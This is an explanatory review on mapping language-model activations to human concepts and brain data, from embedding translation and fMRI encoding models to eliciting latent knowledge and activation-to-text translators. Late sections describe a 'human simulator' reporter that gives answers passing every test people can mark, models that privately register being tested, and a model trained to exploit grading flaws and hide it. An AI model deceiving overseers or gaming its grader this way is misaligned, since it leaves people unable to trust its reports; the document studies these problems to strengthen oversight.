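- A second set of networks, the discriminators, tries to tell translated embeddings from real ones, and the translator learns to fool them.
- An embedding converted into the shared space and back into its own format must stay the same.
- Translating an embedding into the other format and back must return the original.
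- Translation must preserve the similarities between pairs of embeddings.

A translator could pass the discriminators' test by producing realistic embeddings for the wrong passages, and it would pass the round-trip test too if the mix-up were reversible. Requiring it to preserve the similarities between embeddings makes such errors harder, just as the side lengths of an irregular triangle are enough to match its corners to those of a copy.

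The researchers scored the result by checking how often a translated embedding was closer to the correct passage's embedding than to any other. The table shows four of the embedding model pairs.

| Translation | Untranslated, web questions and answers | Translated, web questions and answers | Translated, tweets | Translated, medical records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 0% | 99% | 99% | 60% |
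| Granite to GTE | 0% | 95% | 95% | 8% |
| GTR to E5 | 0% | 84% | 53% | 1% |
| GTE to Stella | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first three pairs start out incompatible, so their results on questions and answers, the kind of text used in training, are remarkable. Gromov-Wasserstein alignment matched almost none of the 8,192 candidates. GTE and Stella are a much easier case, because their embeddings match without translation.

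When embeddings of medical records were translated from Granite to GTE, they were on average as similar to the correct ones as translated embeddings of tweets were (0.85 in both cases), but they rarely identified the right record. Medical records resemble one another, so a translated embedding can be close to the correct one and still miss what distinguishes one record from another. An overseer who tested such a map only on varied everyday text could greatly overestimate how well it works in a specialised field.

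Training is also unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts. Because their translator is nonlinear, its success does not show that a rotation would be enough, although *mini-vec2vec* (2025) pursues the same goal with linear transformations. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) applies the idea to brain data and recovers a common space for several people without shared stimuli.

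Jha and colleagues limit their hypothesis to networks trained with the same objective on the same kind of data. Embedding models fit that description well, since developers train them to place similar texts close together. Developers don't train the middle layers of a chat model to do this, and the part of the space that represents a concept such as deceit could differ between two models.

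## Mapping AI models onto brains and human judgements

A map between two AI models links their internal representations, which may have little to do with how people think. To link a model's activations to human concepts, researchers also need brain recordings or human judgements, such as how similar two colours look. Most work with brain recordings uses encoding models, which predict brain activity from an AI model's activations. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies, 22 of which took this approach.

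### How an encoding model works

A person reads or listens to text in the scanner, and the researchers run the same text through a language model. This gives a table X, with one row per sentence and one column for each number in the model's activation, and a list *y* of one voxel's responses to the same sentences. The encoding model is a list of weights *w*, one per column, that minimises

‖y − Xw‖² + α‖w‖².

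This is ridge regression, which researchers also use to map between brains. The parameter α sets the penalty on large weights, and each voxel gets its own weights. The blood response is slow, so with continuous stories researchers often include several copies of the activations, delayed by 2 to 8 seconds.

The researchers then test the weights on sentences left out of the fitting. They multiply the activations for these sentences by the weights and correlate the predictions with the voxel's measured responses. This correlation, averaged over many voxels, is the model's "brain score". Bhattacharjee and colleagues used the same method with electrodes.

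No model can predict scanner noise, so even a perfect model would score below 1. The highest score that the noise allows is the noise ceiling, and researchers can estimate it by presenting the same stimulus several times. Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, used recordings of eight people who had heard 200 sentences three times each. They kept only voxels with a signal-to-noise ratio above 0.4, which means that the response to the sentences varies at least 0.4 times as much as the noise in a single presentation. Averaging three presentations cuts the variance of the noise to a third. For a voxel exactly at the threshold, the share of variance that comes from the sentences is therefore

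0.4² / (0.4² + 1/3) = 0.32.

A perfect prediction of this voxel's signal would correlate with the measurements at √0.32, or 0.57. If a model's predictions correlate at 0.30, its score relative to this ceiling is 0.30/0.57, or 0.53. The square of 0.53 is 0.28, so the model explains 28% of the variance it could explain. Some studies report the raw correlation and others the corrected one, so their scores are not directly comparable.

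### What else can produce a good score

A model and a brain can respond to the same simple property of a text without sharing any concepts. Sentences with rare or unexpected words are harder to process, and many voxels respond more strongly to them. A language model's activations also reflect how expected each word is, so an encoding model can use them to predict those voxels' responses. The usual measure of how unexpected a word is is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model assigns to the word. Lepori and colleagues found that, in the voxels that respond most to difficult sentences, a sentence's average surprisal alone predicted the responses as well as surprisal combined with the model's activations.

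Researchers control for such effects in several ways. One is to predict the brain activity from simple properties first, then test whether the language model explains any of what remains. Another is to repeat the analysis with an untrained model, which has random weights and has learned nothing about meaning, but whose activations still reflect properties such as word order and how often a word recurs. López-Cardona and colleagues describe a study that compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size. Several other studies had found that larger models predict brain activity better, but with this control the advantage shrank or reversed. Larger models have longer activations, which give the regression more inputs.

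Because the regression is flexible, it can fit noise, as maps between brains can. The model that Lepori and colleagues used produces 2,304 numbers per sentence, and they trained each regression on only about 160 sentences. Testing on new sentences reveals overfitting, but a flexible procedure can still hide differences between models. In *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) found no strong differences in how well 15 models predicted brain activity. They attribute this to their method, which picked the best layer of each model and tuned the penalty separately for each part of the data.

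Encoding models also predict in only one direction, from the AI model to the brain. Suppose a language model separately represents whether a sentence mentions an animal, a place or a lie, and a voxel responds only to animals. The weights (2, 0, 0) might predict that voxel perfectly. The encoding model would get the highest possible score, although nothing in the data shows that any part of the brain represents lies in the same way, or at all. So a high average score is weak evidence about any particular concept.

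A model also doesn't need brain-like activations to be good at language. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) compares two versions of the older language model BERT, one trained to keep its ability to predict brain activity and the other trained to lose it. On brain recordings of people reading *Harry Potter*, the second version's predictions were significantly worse for six participants, but its language modelling was not significantly worse.

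### Matching SAE features to voxels

The weights of an ordinary encoding model are hard to interpret because individual numbers in an activation rarely have a clear meaning. If the columns of X are SAE features instead, people can often name the feature each weight applies to, and the largest weights suggest which concepts a voxel responds to.

Lepori and colleagues did this with Gemma 2, a small language model from Google, and an SAE with about 32,000 features. The SAE's features form five nested sets. The first set gives a rough reconstruction of the activations, and each later set adds finer detail. For each voxel, the researchers used a form of regression that sets most weights to zero, then refitted the weights of the remaining features with surprisal included. An average of only 18 features per voxel predicted the responses about as well as the full activations.

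Earlier work on the same recordings identified voxels that respond more to sentences with abstract meanings. Lepori and colleagues examined 20 of these voxels in each person, 160 in all. A feature for places and scenes lowered the predicted response in 156 of them, and a feature for informal talk about emotions and relationships raised it in 144. Other features that often predicted brain responses concerned people in the news, possessive pronouns, questions, consequences and failure. But one of the two most common features in the language areas simply tracked how many pieces the model had split a sentence into, which depends on how rare the words are.

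The method also suggested an interpretation for some previously uncharacterised voxels, which responded reliably to the sentences but did not fit the known distinctions between hard and easy or abstract and concrete. Most of those examined remained unexplained, but 32 formed a group that responded to content about people, including relationships, actions and pronouns. The researchers then looked for voxels with the same profile elsewhere in the left hemisphere. Five of the eight people had more than three, and 80% of these voxels lay in a region associated with thinking about other people's minds, compared with 23% of other well-predicted voxels. The search did not use location, so this is good evidence that the feature profile identifies something real.

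The evidence for individual features is weaker. All eight people heard the same 200 sentences, so a chance correlation between two properties of those sentences would show up in every brain. If the sentences about scenery also happened to be calmer, for example, a scenery feature could predict voxels that respond to calm. Testing the feature on new sentences could rule this out, but agreement between participants cannot.

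The encoding models also relied disproportionately on the 128 most general features, which make up only 0.4% of the dictionary. This may be because people and language models share broad distinctions but not fine ones, or because fMRI is too coarse to detect the fine ones. In either case, a narrow concept such as deceit might have no detectable counterpart in a scan.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) compared groups of features rather than single ones. They trained SAEs on GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 and used fMRI recordings of eight people who had each listened to about six hours of stories. GPT-4 sorted the features into types, such as semantic and syntactic, and two people checked a sample. In GPT-2 XL's best layer, all the features together predicted brain activity with a correlation of 0.304. The semantic features alone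 reached 0.285, and an equal number of random features reached 0.198. The random features' fairly good result shows how much of a brain score can come from having many features of any kind.

Before looking at the results, Guo and colleagues used three earlier lines of research to predict which of five brain regions would be linked to which of five kinds of meaning. They predicted links for 10 of the 25 possible pairings. Seven pairings were statistically significant, including six of the predicted ones. If seven pairings were picked at random, the chance that at least six would be among the 10 predicted is 0.7%. The table shows the pairings the researchers single out.

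| Kind of meaning | Brain regions, with the correlation between predicted and measured activity |
|---|---|
| Concrete things and animals | Posterior temporal cortex (0.141), angular gyrus (0.131) |
| Emotion | Anterior temporal cortex (0.128), dorsomedial prefrontal cortex (0.121) |
| Social life and mental states | Anterior temporal cortex (0.122), inferior frontal cortex (0.119) |
| Space and location | Angular gyrus (0.135), posterior temporal cortex (0.124) |

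The fifth kind, the structure of events, has no pairing in this list. All eight pairings in the table were predicted, but only six predicted pairings were significant, so at least two in the table were not. The correlations are also small. With a correlation of 0.141, the features for concrete things explain about 2% of the variance in posterior temporal responses, without correction for noise. The pattern shows where broad kinds of meaning are easiest to predict, but it is too weak to identify what a person is thinking about from a few voxels.

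In vision, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) matched features to voxels without fitting any weights, in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*. They trained SAEs on every layer of six vision models, then compared how strongly each photograph from the Natural Scenes Dataset activated each feature and each voxel. They assigned each voxel the feature with the most similar activity, using what is in effect a correlation.

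The highest correlation between a voxel and its best-matching feature was 0.76, but the average over all the voxels studied was only 0.24. Choosing the best of many features inflates these correlations, though probably not by much here, because with 9,000 photographs the best of a million unrelated features would typically correlate with a voxel at about 0.05. The average match is therefore above chance but weak, and the best single feature usually accounts for about 6% of a voxel's variance.

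The clearest counterparts were in brain areas already known to respond most strongly to one category. Mao and colleagues took the features that best matched the areas for faces, bodies, scenes, written words and food, and found that the photographs that activated each feature most showed the expected content. The separation was not perfect, since the features for faces and bodies matched similar parts of the cortex, and the food feature also matched early visual areas, which respond to simple properties such as edges. Because the researchers started from areas whose categories they already knew, the result confirms known concepts rather than revealing new ones.

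### The same meaning in different languages and pictures

Using different languages removes many of the superficial features that a model and a brain might share. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (Zada, Nastase and colleagues, 2025) used fMRI recordings of 49 English speakers, 35 Chinese speakers and nearly 30 French speakers who listened to *The Little Prince* in their own language. It also used three versions of BERT, each trained on only one of the languages.

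They first compared the models with one another. After matching about 1,650 sentences across the translations, they fitted a Procrustes rotation between two models on half of the sentences and tested it on the rest. The correlation was higher than for untrained models put through the same procedure, by 0.05 in the first layer and 0.15 in the later middle layers. So models trained on separate languages develop some common geometry, but a rotation captures only a modest part of what each represents.

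The researchers then, for example, fitted an encoding model from the English BERT to one English speaker's brain activity. They used it to predict activity during a part of the story left out of the fitting, and compared the prediction with the average activity of the French or Chinese listeners. The predictions worked across much of the same network of regions as within a language. The maps of accuracy across the brain within and between languages correlated at 0.97. Accuracy was slightly lower between languages, with significant differences in areas that process speech sounds.

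Zada and colleagues also tested a multilingual BERT, using translations of the story into 55 more languages. They trained an encoding model on a person's native language, then replaced the text with a version in one of the other 57 languages. For English speakers, the more similar a language's activations were to the English ones, the better those activations predicted brain activity. The correlation across languages was 0.87 for English speakers and 0.79 for French speakers. The common space therefore still contains systematic differences between languages.

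Shared meaning is the most natural explanation for these results, because the languages differ in sound and grammar. But a faithful translation also tends to preserve simpler properties, such as which sentences are long and which scenes are exciting. The study used only one story, a children's book in professional translations meant to stay close to the original, so it provides little evidence about concepts that translate badly.

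Ryskina and colleagues looked for brain regions that respond to a concept however it is presented. Their data came from 17 people who saw 180 concepts in three forms: in a sentence, in a cloud of related words and with a picture. For each voxel, they made a list of its average response to every concept in each form and correlated the lists:

C = (r(sentence, picture) + r(sentence, cloud) + r(picture, cloud)) / 3.

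A voxel that responds strongly to "bird" and weakly to "art" in all three forms gets a high score. Three regions in the left hemisphere stood out, one mainly in the temporal lobe, one in the frontal lobe, and one in areas involved in vision on the underside of the brain.

Language models predicted activity better in regions that responded more consistently to concepts. Across 360 areas of the cortex, the correlation between consistency and prediction accuracy was 0.79 for sentences and 0.74 for word clouds. It was only 0.17 for pictures, because the models also predicted activity in visual areas that respond to images but not consistently to concepts. In the region on the underside of the brain, predictions were better where consistency was higher, but sensitivity to language made almost no difference. This suggests that the models capture something about concepts beyond sentence processing.

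Cleaner recordings would raise both consistency and accuracy, which could create such a correlation, but the overall trend held after a correction for noise. A harder problem is that the concept's name was on the screen in all three forms, even next to the pictures, so some of the consistency could come from people reading the same word three times. Showing the pictures without words would be a better test.

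### Using human judgements instead of brain recordings

Judgements contain less noise than brain scans and are much cheaper to collect. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* applies the unpaired colour-matching method described earlier to language models. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 pairs of colours, written as six-character web codes, and asked them to rate how different the two colours in each pair were. They then matched the models' colours to those of the 426 people with typical colour vision in the earlier study, and ran the same test on two colour formulas, LAB and RGB.

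| Compared with typical human judgements | Correlation between distance tables | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB formula | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB formula | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| Guessing | – | 1.1% |

GPT-4's structure is close enough to the human one to match 85 of the 93 colours without labels. The LAB formula's correlation is only slightly lower, but it matches just four colours, so GPT-4 was probably not just applying that formula. The judgements of people with atypical colour vision correlated with GPT-4's at 0.67, but the method matched only one colour. GPT-4 therefore reproduced the typical arrangement of colours in particular.

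The 91.4% is higher than the 51% that Kawakita and colleagues found between groups of people, but this doesn't show that GPT-4 is more typical than people are. They compared groups of 128, while this study averaged over all 426 people, which reduces noise. More importantly, the study compared only GPT-4's answers, since the researchers had no access to its activations. A model could give humanlike ratings by drawing on what people have written about colour, while the internal representations it uses for other tasks are arranged differently. An overseer who wants to read the model's internal state would have to repeat the test on activations.

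Researchers can also use human judgements to change a model. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025), a summary of a paper in *Nature*, explains how Google DeepMind did this with vision models. The judgements were people's choices of the odd one out among three pictures. A model's odd one out is the picture left after pairing the two with the most similar representations.

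Most people shown a fox, a starfish and a cat pick the starfish as the odd one out. Many vision models pick the cat, because they give too much weight to background and texture. As a made-up example, a model might rate the similarity of the fox and the starfish at 0.6, the fox and the cat at 0.5, and the cat and the starfish at 0.3, which makes the cat the odd one out. To agree with people, the model needs to rate the fox as more similar to the cat than to the starfish.

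The researchers had millions of human judgements, but these covered only a few thousand pictures. Training a large model directly on so few pictures would have made it memorise them and lose some of its other skills. They therefore used three steps:

1. They froze a large vision model and trained a small added layer to reproduce the human choices. This gave them a "teacher".
2. They used the teacher to make millions of odd-one-out choices for a million other pictures.
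3. They trained other vision models on the teacher's choices.

After this training, the models' answers matched people's much more often, including on new odd-one-out questions and on tasks of arranging many pictures by similarity. Pictures of two dogs moved closer together in the models' space, while an owl and a truck moved further apart. The models were least certain about the questions that people took longest to answer. They also became better at learning a new category from one picture and at handling unfamiliar kinds of image, so arranging pictures as people do seems to be useful for more than matching human judgements.

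In the terms of Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, this increases the similarity between two systems rather than measuring it or bridging the systems. That makes a later map to human concepts easier to fit, but the agreement is no longer independent evidence that models and people converge. The other models will also learn any mistakes the teacher makes on kinds of pictures that were missing from the human data. And a person's choice of odd one out shows which similarities matter in that task, but the concepts an overseer cares about may depend on other similarities.

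### Whether agreement comes from the world or from shared constraints

The Platonic representation hypothesis attributes agreement between models and people to the structure of the world. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes that systems develop similar representations to the extent that they face similar constraints, such as their senses, goals, resources and surroundings. In biology, an organism's "umwelt" is the part of the world that it can perceive and that matters to it. A bee sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers but not red, because its eyes and way of life differ from ours. For an AI model, the constraints include its architecture, training data and objective.

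The two hypotheses explain differences between systems in opposite ways. If all good systems converge on one best representation, the remaining differences should be errors or noise, and should shrink as systems improve. If constraints determine each system's representation, some differences are useful adaptations and will remain. Bosch and colleagues point to systematic differences, such as many vision models' reliance on texture where people rely on shape. They add that models rarely reach the noise ceiling when they predict brain activity, so the models miss something that people have in common.

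They also argue that the existing evidence comes from an unusually narrow range of systems. People took the photographs, wrote the captions, named the categories and chose the tasks, and both main kinds of vision model have built-in assumptions that suit human images, so it is unsurprising that these models resemble human brains more than they might resemble a bat's. All the studies in this section have the same limitation, because *The Little Prince*, photographs of everyday scenes and nearly everything that language models learn from are part of a human Umwelt.

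The argument is persuasive as a warning, but the Umwelt hypothesis is hard to test at present, because almost any similarity can be attributed to a shared constraint and almost any difference to some other constraint. Bosch and colleagues accept that a few representations may be universal, such as those for solid obstacles, so finding one would not refute them. They suggest training models on much less human data, with other senses and goals, to see where the similarity ends. In practice, the two hypotheses differ in what they imply about extrapolation. If the Platonic hypothesis is right, a map that works for familiar concepts should improve for other concepts as models become more capable. If the Umwelt hypothesis is right, the map could fail wherever the model's task has no human equivalent, however capable the model becomes.

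### Holding models to the standard of another brain

A flexible map can hide the differences that would decide this question, while a very strict one can reject models for differences that also exist between people. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena et al., 2025) proposes choosing the maps by first comparing brains with each other. Researchers find the smallest set of maps that translates as accurately as possible between the brains of members of the same species, which the paper calls the inter-animal transform class. They then allow exactly those maps between a model and a brain. A good model should translate into a subject's brain as accurately as another subject's brain does.

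The comparison has to work in both directions, as it does between two brains. In the earlier example, a model that represented animals, places and lies could predict a voxel that responded only to animals, but the voxel would predict only the model's animal feature, not its features for places or lies. The two-way test thus detects content that the model has and the recorded brain region lacks. Noise in real recordings would also lower the brain-to-model score, so the fair comparison is with the score between two people.

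To find the right kind of map, Thobani and colleagues use two criteria. It should predict one subject's responses from the same brain area in another subject, and it should not make different areas look alike. They combine these in a score:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

Here *a* is the average mismatch between an area and the same area in other subjects, and *b* is the average mismatch with all other areas. If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.8, the score is 0.75. A map that is too strict raises *a*, because it fails to match even the same area across subjects. A map that is too flexible lowers *b*, because it can turn one area's responses into another's.

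They tested this on artificial "subjects", copies of one vision network they had trained from different random starting points. Linear maps worked only moderately well between the same layers of two copies because of the activation function, which turns each unit's total input into an output. In these networks, this function is ln(1 + eˣ), which is close to *x* for large inputs and close to zero for very negative ones. The inputs to this function were related almost linearly between two copies, but the outputs were not.

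Suppose three pictures give a unit in one network inputs of 3, 0 and −3, and a unit in another network inputs of −3, 0 and 3. Reversing the sign converts one set of inputs into the other exactly. After the activation function, the outputs are about 3.05, 0.69 and 0.05 in the first network and 0.05, 0.69 and 3.05 in the second, and no straight line maps one set onto the other exactly. The best line predicts 1.72 for the middle picture instead of 0.69. Thobani and colleagues solve this by working out the inputs from the outputs, applying a linear map to the inputs and then applying the activation function again.

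This map, which took account of how the networks work, was the best overall. It was more accurate than a linear one and better at keeping different layers apart. The most flexible method, a deep network trained on a million response patterns, was hardly more accurate and made different layers look more alike. The strictest method, which matched individual units, did worse on both criteria.

Nobody knows the exact activation function of real neurons, so the researchers use an approximation. They report that the approach also works on mouse recordings and human fMRI, where it predicts accurately and separates brain areas clearly. Their comparisons favour vision models that arrange their units on a surface, so that neighbouring units respond alike, as neurons in the visual cortex do.

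The standard applies to whole brain areas or layers, so a model could pass it and still represent a particular concept differently from human brains. It also requires enough data from several people to measure how well one brain predicts another for the material being tested. Such data exist for photographs and stories, but not for most of the concepts that would matter in overseeing an AI system.

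## What overseers would need from a map

Suppose a map links one direction in a language model's activations to the human concept of lying, and the activations move along that direction while the model reassures a customer. An overseer can rely on this reading only if three conditions hold. The direction has to track lying rather than, say, talk about money. It also has to affect what the model does, because otherwise changing it would correct nothing. Finally, the map has to stay accurate on inputs unlike those it was fitted on. Most accuracy scores for maps between brains and models measure predictions for held-out items similar to the ones used for fitting, so a map can score well without meeting any of these conditions.

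### Agreeing on concepts before values

Rane, Bruna and colleagues argue in *Concept Alignment* (2024) that people and AI systems must share concepts before anyone can align their values. Young children who see equal amounts of liquid poured into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one think the tall glass contains more. A child and an adult might both want to share juice fairly and still disagree about who got more, because the child lacks the concept of volume.

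Two systems can use the same word without sharing a concept. One image classifier learned to label pictures "wolf" when there was snow in the background. Rane and colleagues relate this to a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist sees someone point at a rabbit and say "gavagai". The word could mean a rabbit, an attached part of a rabbit or a stage in a rabbit's life, and everything the linguist observes fits all three.

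Comparing internal representations provides evidence that words alone cannot, but Rane and colleagues warn that even matching representations do not guarantee that a model uses a concept as people do. The match also need not be perfect, since two people can discuss apples while one imagines a sweet red apple and the other a tart green one. How close it must be depends on the decision overseers will base on it.

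### When the AI system models something people cannot see

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case in which people cannot supply the right labels. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system carries out the sequence whose forecast looks best to people. In some forecasts, a thief has altered the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond. To forecast that picture accurately, the predictor has to represent the tampering in some form, although the picture doesn't show it. The aim is to train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

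ARC, the research organisation behind the report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. This is called ontology identification, because an ontology is the set of things and properties someone uses to describe the world. The predictor might represent what occupies every position (x, y, z), while people think in terms of "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". A direct translator is a reporter that looks up the diamond's position and converts it into the human categories. Another possible reporter, the human simulator, computes what a person would conclude from the predicted video.

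| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label from a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe, camera working | Present | Present | Present |
| Diamond stolen in plain view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Diamond stolen, camera altered undetectably | Gone | Present | Present |

The two reporters give different answers only when the camera has been altered, and in those cases the person's label is wrong. Training on those cases would favour the human simulator, and leaving them out would give both reporters the same score. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues more generally that a training objective cannot depend directly on variables hidden from the developers.

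The human simulator is a worse problem than fitting hyperalignment on too narrow a sample. Testing on other material exposes a narrow fit, but the human simulator gives plausible answers that pass every test people can mark.

Christiano and colleagues consider penalties that might favour the direct translator. A penalty on complexity might rule out the human simulator, which has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the direct translator becomes more complex as the AI's model of the world grows, and could end up the more complex of the two. A penalty on computing time is more promising, because the direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, though they also find cases where this fails. They want methods that work in the worst case, so they reject a method if a counterexample is possible, even if it is unlikely. They therefore show that ordinary training doesn't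 guarantee an honest reporter, but not that real reporters will usually be human simulators.

Other work examines when a translation must exist. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) looks for a map φ from the states of a new world model to those of an old one. If U assigns a value to each old state, then U(φ(s)) gives the value of a new state *s*. The structure of the two models should determine φ, regardless of how their states are labeled. Unpaired alignment relies on the same principle. *Natural Latents* (2025) proves that certain conditions guarantee that one agent's concepts are a function of another's, and that no more general conditions do so without further assumptions. The guarantee still holds if the conditions are met with small errors, but someone has to check whether a concept such as deceit meets them in a particular model.

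### Interpreting feedback through people's beliefs

Mistaken labels can still be useful if developers know what the person believed. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, make this precise. They describe a person's ontology as a list of features, and λ_f is the degree to which feature *f* is really present in what an AI system did. If R_f is how much the person values that feature, the behaviour's true value is

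G = Σ_f λ_f R_f.

The person cannot always observe λ_f, so their feedback reflects the strengths they believe in, ε_f:

feedback = Σ_f ε_f R_f.

In an early experiment, evaluators watched a video of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought the hand had grasped a ball when it was only in front of the ball. Suppose an evaluator values a grasped ball at 1 and everything else at 0. When the evaluator makes this mistake, the true value is 0 but the feedback is 1. Training that credits this feedback to what actually happened will reward the robot for holding its hand in front of the ball. If the developers know what the evaluator believed, they can credit the feedback to grasping instead.

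Some ambiguity may remain. If the evaluator assumes that every grasped ball has also been lifted, the feedback reveals only the combined value of grasping and lifting, which is a problem if the robot can grasp without lifting. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the evaluator's beliefs about different observations cover all the combinations of features that can occur.

Nobody can write down a person's full list of features. Lang and Forré show that a substitute list can be enough if a linear map turns it into the person's features in a way that fits that person's beliefs. They compare this map to the one in a sparse autoencoder and suggest adapting a large AI model to supply the substitute list. The proposal is theoretical, and it depends on the AI model containing what the person's features require.

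### Finding concepts missing from the human list

A list of human concepts may also omit a concept that the AI model uses. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, propose a test for such gaps. They imagine a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and describes every position by its distances to the North and South Poles. On the surface, moving towards one pole means moving away from the other. Going below the surface shortens both distances at once, which the traveller can't make sense of without the concept of depth.

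The test compares the directions of two known concepts, *r* and *l*, with an unlabelled direction *j*, such as an SAE feature. Z is the similarity between the known concepts, and S is the similarity of each to the unlabelled direction. The three are "frustrated" if

sign(Z_rl) ≠ sign(S_rj × S_lj).

For example, suppose the two known concepts have a similarity of −0.6 to each other, and similarities of −0.5 and −0.4 to the unlabelled direction. The signs conflict because the product of the last two similarities is positive (0.2), while the first similarity is negative. One might expect the known concepts to resemble each other, since both oppose the same direction, but they oppose each other. The size of the product measures how strong the conflict is.

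Parisini and colleagues use a weighted score rather than ordinary angles to measure similarity. The score gives more weight to directions that change a predictor's answer on the task, especially for inputs near the border between two answers. They simulated 50 datasets for a flat Earth and 50 for a round one. The weighted score was higher for the round Earth (p = 0.005), while ordinary angles did not differ significantly between the two (p = 0.12). In language and vision tasks, adding the missing concept to an interpretable model rearranged the concepts it had already learned.

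A conflict of signs suggests, but doesn't prove, that something is missing. The vote shares of three parties can all be negatively correlated with one another because the parties compete for the same votes, and no fourth concept is needed to explain it. The test also doesn't show what the unlabelled direction means, so people have to work that out.

### Training a model to stay translatable

In 2022, Paul Bricman proposed training the AI model itself so that its activations remain translatable, an idea called representational tethers. All the information in the model would pass through one narrow layer. A translator *f* would turn that layer's activation *h* into a human representation, either a pattern of brain activity or a piece of text, and another translator *g* would turn it back. Training would add two penalties to the model's usual objective, which can be written as

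‖h − g(f(h))‖² + D(f(h), human data).

The left-hand term is the adequacy loss, which is small if the round trip recovers the original activation. The right-hand term is the fluency loss, where D measures how much the translation differs from real brain recordings or real writing. Either loss is easy to minimize alone. Two brain states standing for 0 and 1 could encode any activation exactly, but the resulting sequence would look nothing like real brain activity. Fluent text about the weather would look natural but carry no information about *h*. Minimizing both losses together should push the model towards concepts that people can express.

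The model could also continue its work from the translated version, g(f(h)), so that anything lost in translation would harm its performance. *ELK contest submission* applies similar reasoning to the diamond problem by making the predictor pass its understanding through questions and answers in ordinary language. A human simulator would pass on less information than a direct translator, so the predictions would suffer if training includes situations that require more than human understanding. However, the model could then use only what human terms can express, which may exclude useful concepts with no human counterpart.

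The brain version also has practical problems. People cannot read patterns of brain activity, and Bricman estimated that public datasets covered only about 30,000 participants, each for a short time. Bricman considered text the most realistic option.

A more basic objection is that the translators could be arbitrary. Suppose *f* writes "blue" whenever the model represents red, and "red" whenever it represents blue, while *g* reverses the swap. The adequacy loss is zero and most sentences still read naturally, but an overseer reads the wrong colour every time.

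Bricman offers two replies. A small set of paired examples, like those used in machine translation, would reveal the swap. Context would also help, because red flowers go with romance more than blue ones do, and a code that reads naturally in every context would be almost the same as a correct translation. This second reply relies on the irregular relations among colours, which also let unpaired alignment match colours between groups of people. Context helps less with concepts that occur in nearly the same contexts, such as "the diamond is there" and "people think the diamond is there". Examples labelled by people cannot separate these two when those people are mistaken.

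### Turning activations into text

Researchers have since built translators from activations to text, mostly without changing the models they read. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Training used about a million examples and took 10 hours on one high-end chip for a model with 8 billion parameters, or 90 hours for one with 70 billion. Anthropic's shorter account, also titled *Activation Oracles*, describes a test on a model trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The researchers know the word, so they can check whether the oracle finds it.

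A method can more easily pass many other tests without reading anything the model has computed. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes the problem of text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from an activation and then answers from that text, as any reader could. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) achieved strong results on a common task without access to the target model's internals, and found that descriptions may reflect the describing model's knowledge more than the target model's.

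*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), that doesn't use questions and answers. One language model, the verbalizer, writes a description of an activation, and another, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate. This is Bricman's adequacy loss applied to a model that stays fixed. To keep the text readable, the researchers first train both parts on summaries written by an AI model, then penalise the verbalizer for drifting from where it started. Reconstructions explain 30% to 40% of the variance in activations after the first stage and 60% to 80% at the end.

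They checked the descriptions in several ways:

- **Known facts.** A grader used the descriptions to answer questions about the input, such as its topic. Accuracy rose during training, though for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, only from 83% to 86% on one set of classification questions.
- **Other methods.** The descriptions generally agreed with the SAE features active at the same point.
- **Hidden awareness of tests.** Nobody can observe directly whether a model represents a conversation as a test. The researchers therefore made test prompts more realistic, or pushed activations along a direction for being tested, and the NLA readings moved as expected. Readings of test awareness rose above 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test in its output.
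- **Auditing.** An AI agent investigated a model that the researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its grading and conceal this. With an NLA, the agent could identify the cause without seeing the training data.

These results are impressive, but individual claims in the descriptions are unreliable. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, split the descriptions from four publicly released NLAs into separate claims and compared them with the input text. The text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims. A reader who saw only the descriptions could still classify the inputs correctly 79% to 86% of the time, so a description may get specific details wrong and still identify the general subject.

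A claim that the text doesn't support can still be an accurate reading of the model. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 unexpectedly answered an English prompt in Russian, the NLA had described the user as a Russian speaker long before the answer, though nothing in the text showed this. The researchers later found faulty training data that explained the behaviour. Comparing claims with the text can therefore expose invented quotations, but it cannot show what the model represents.

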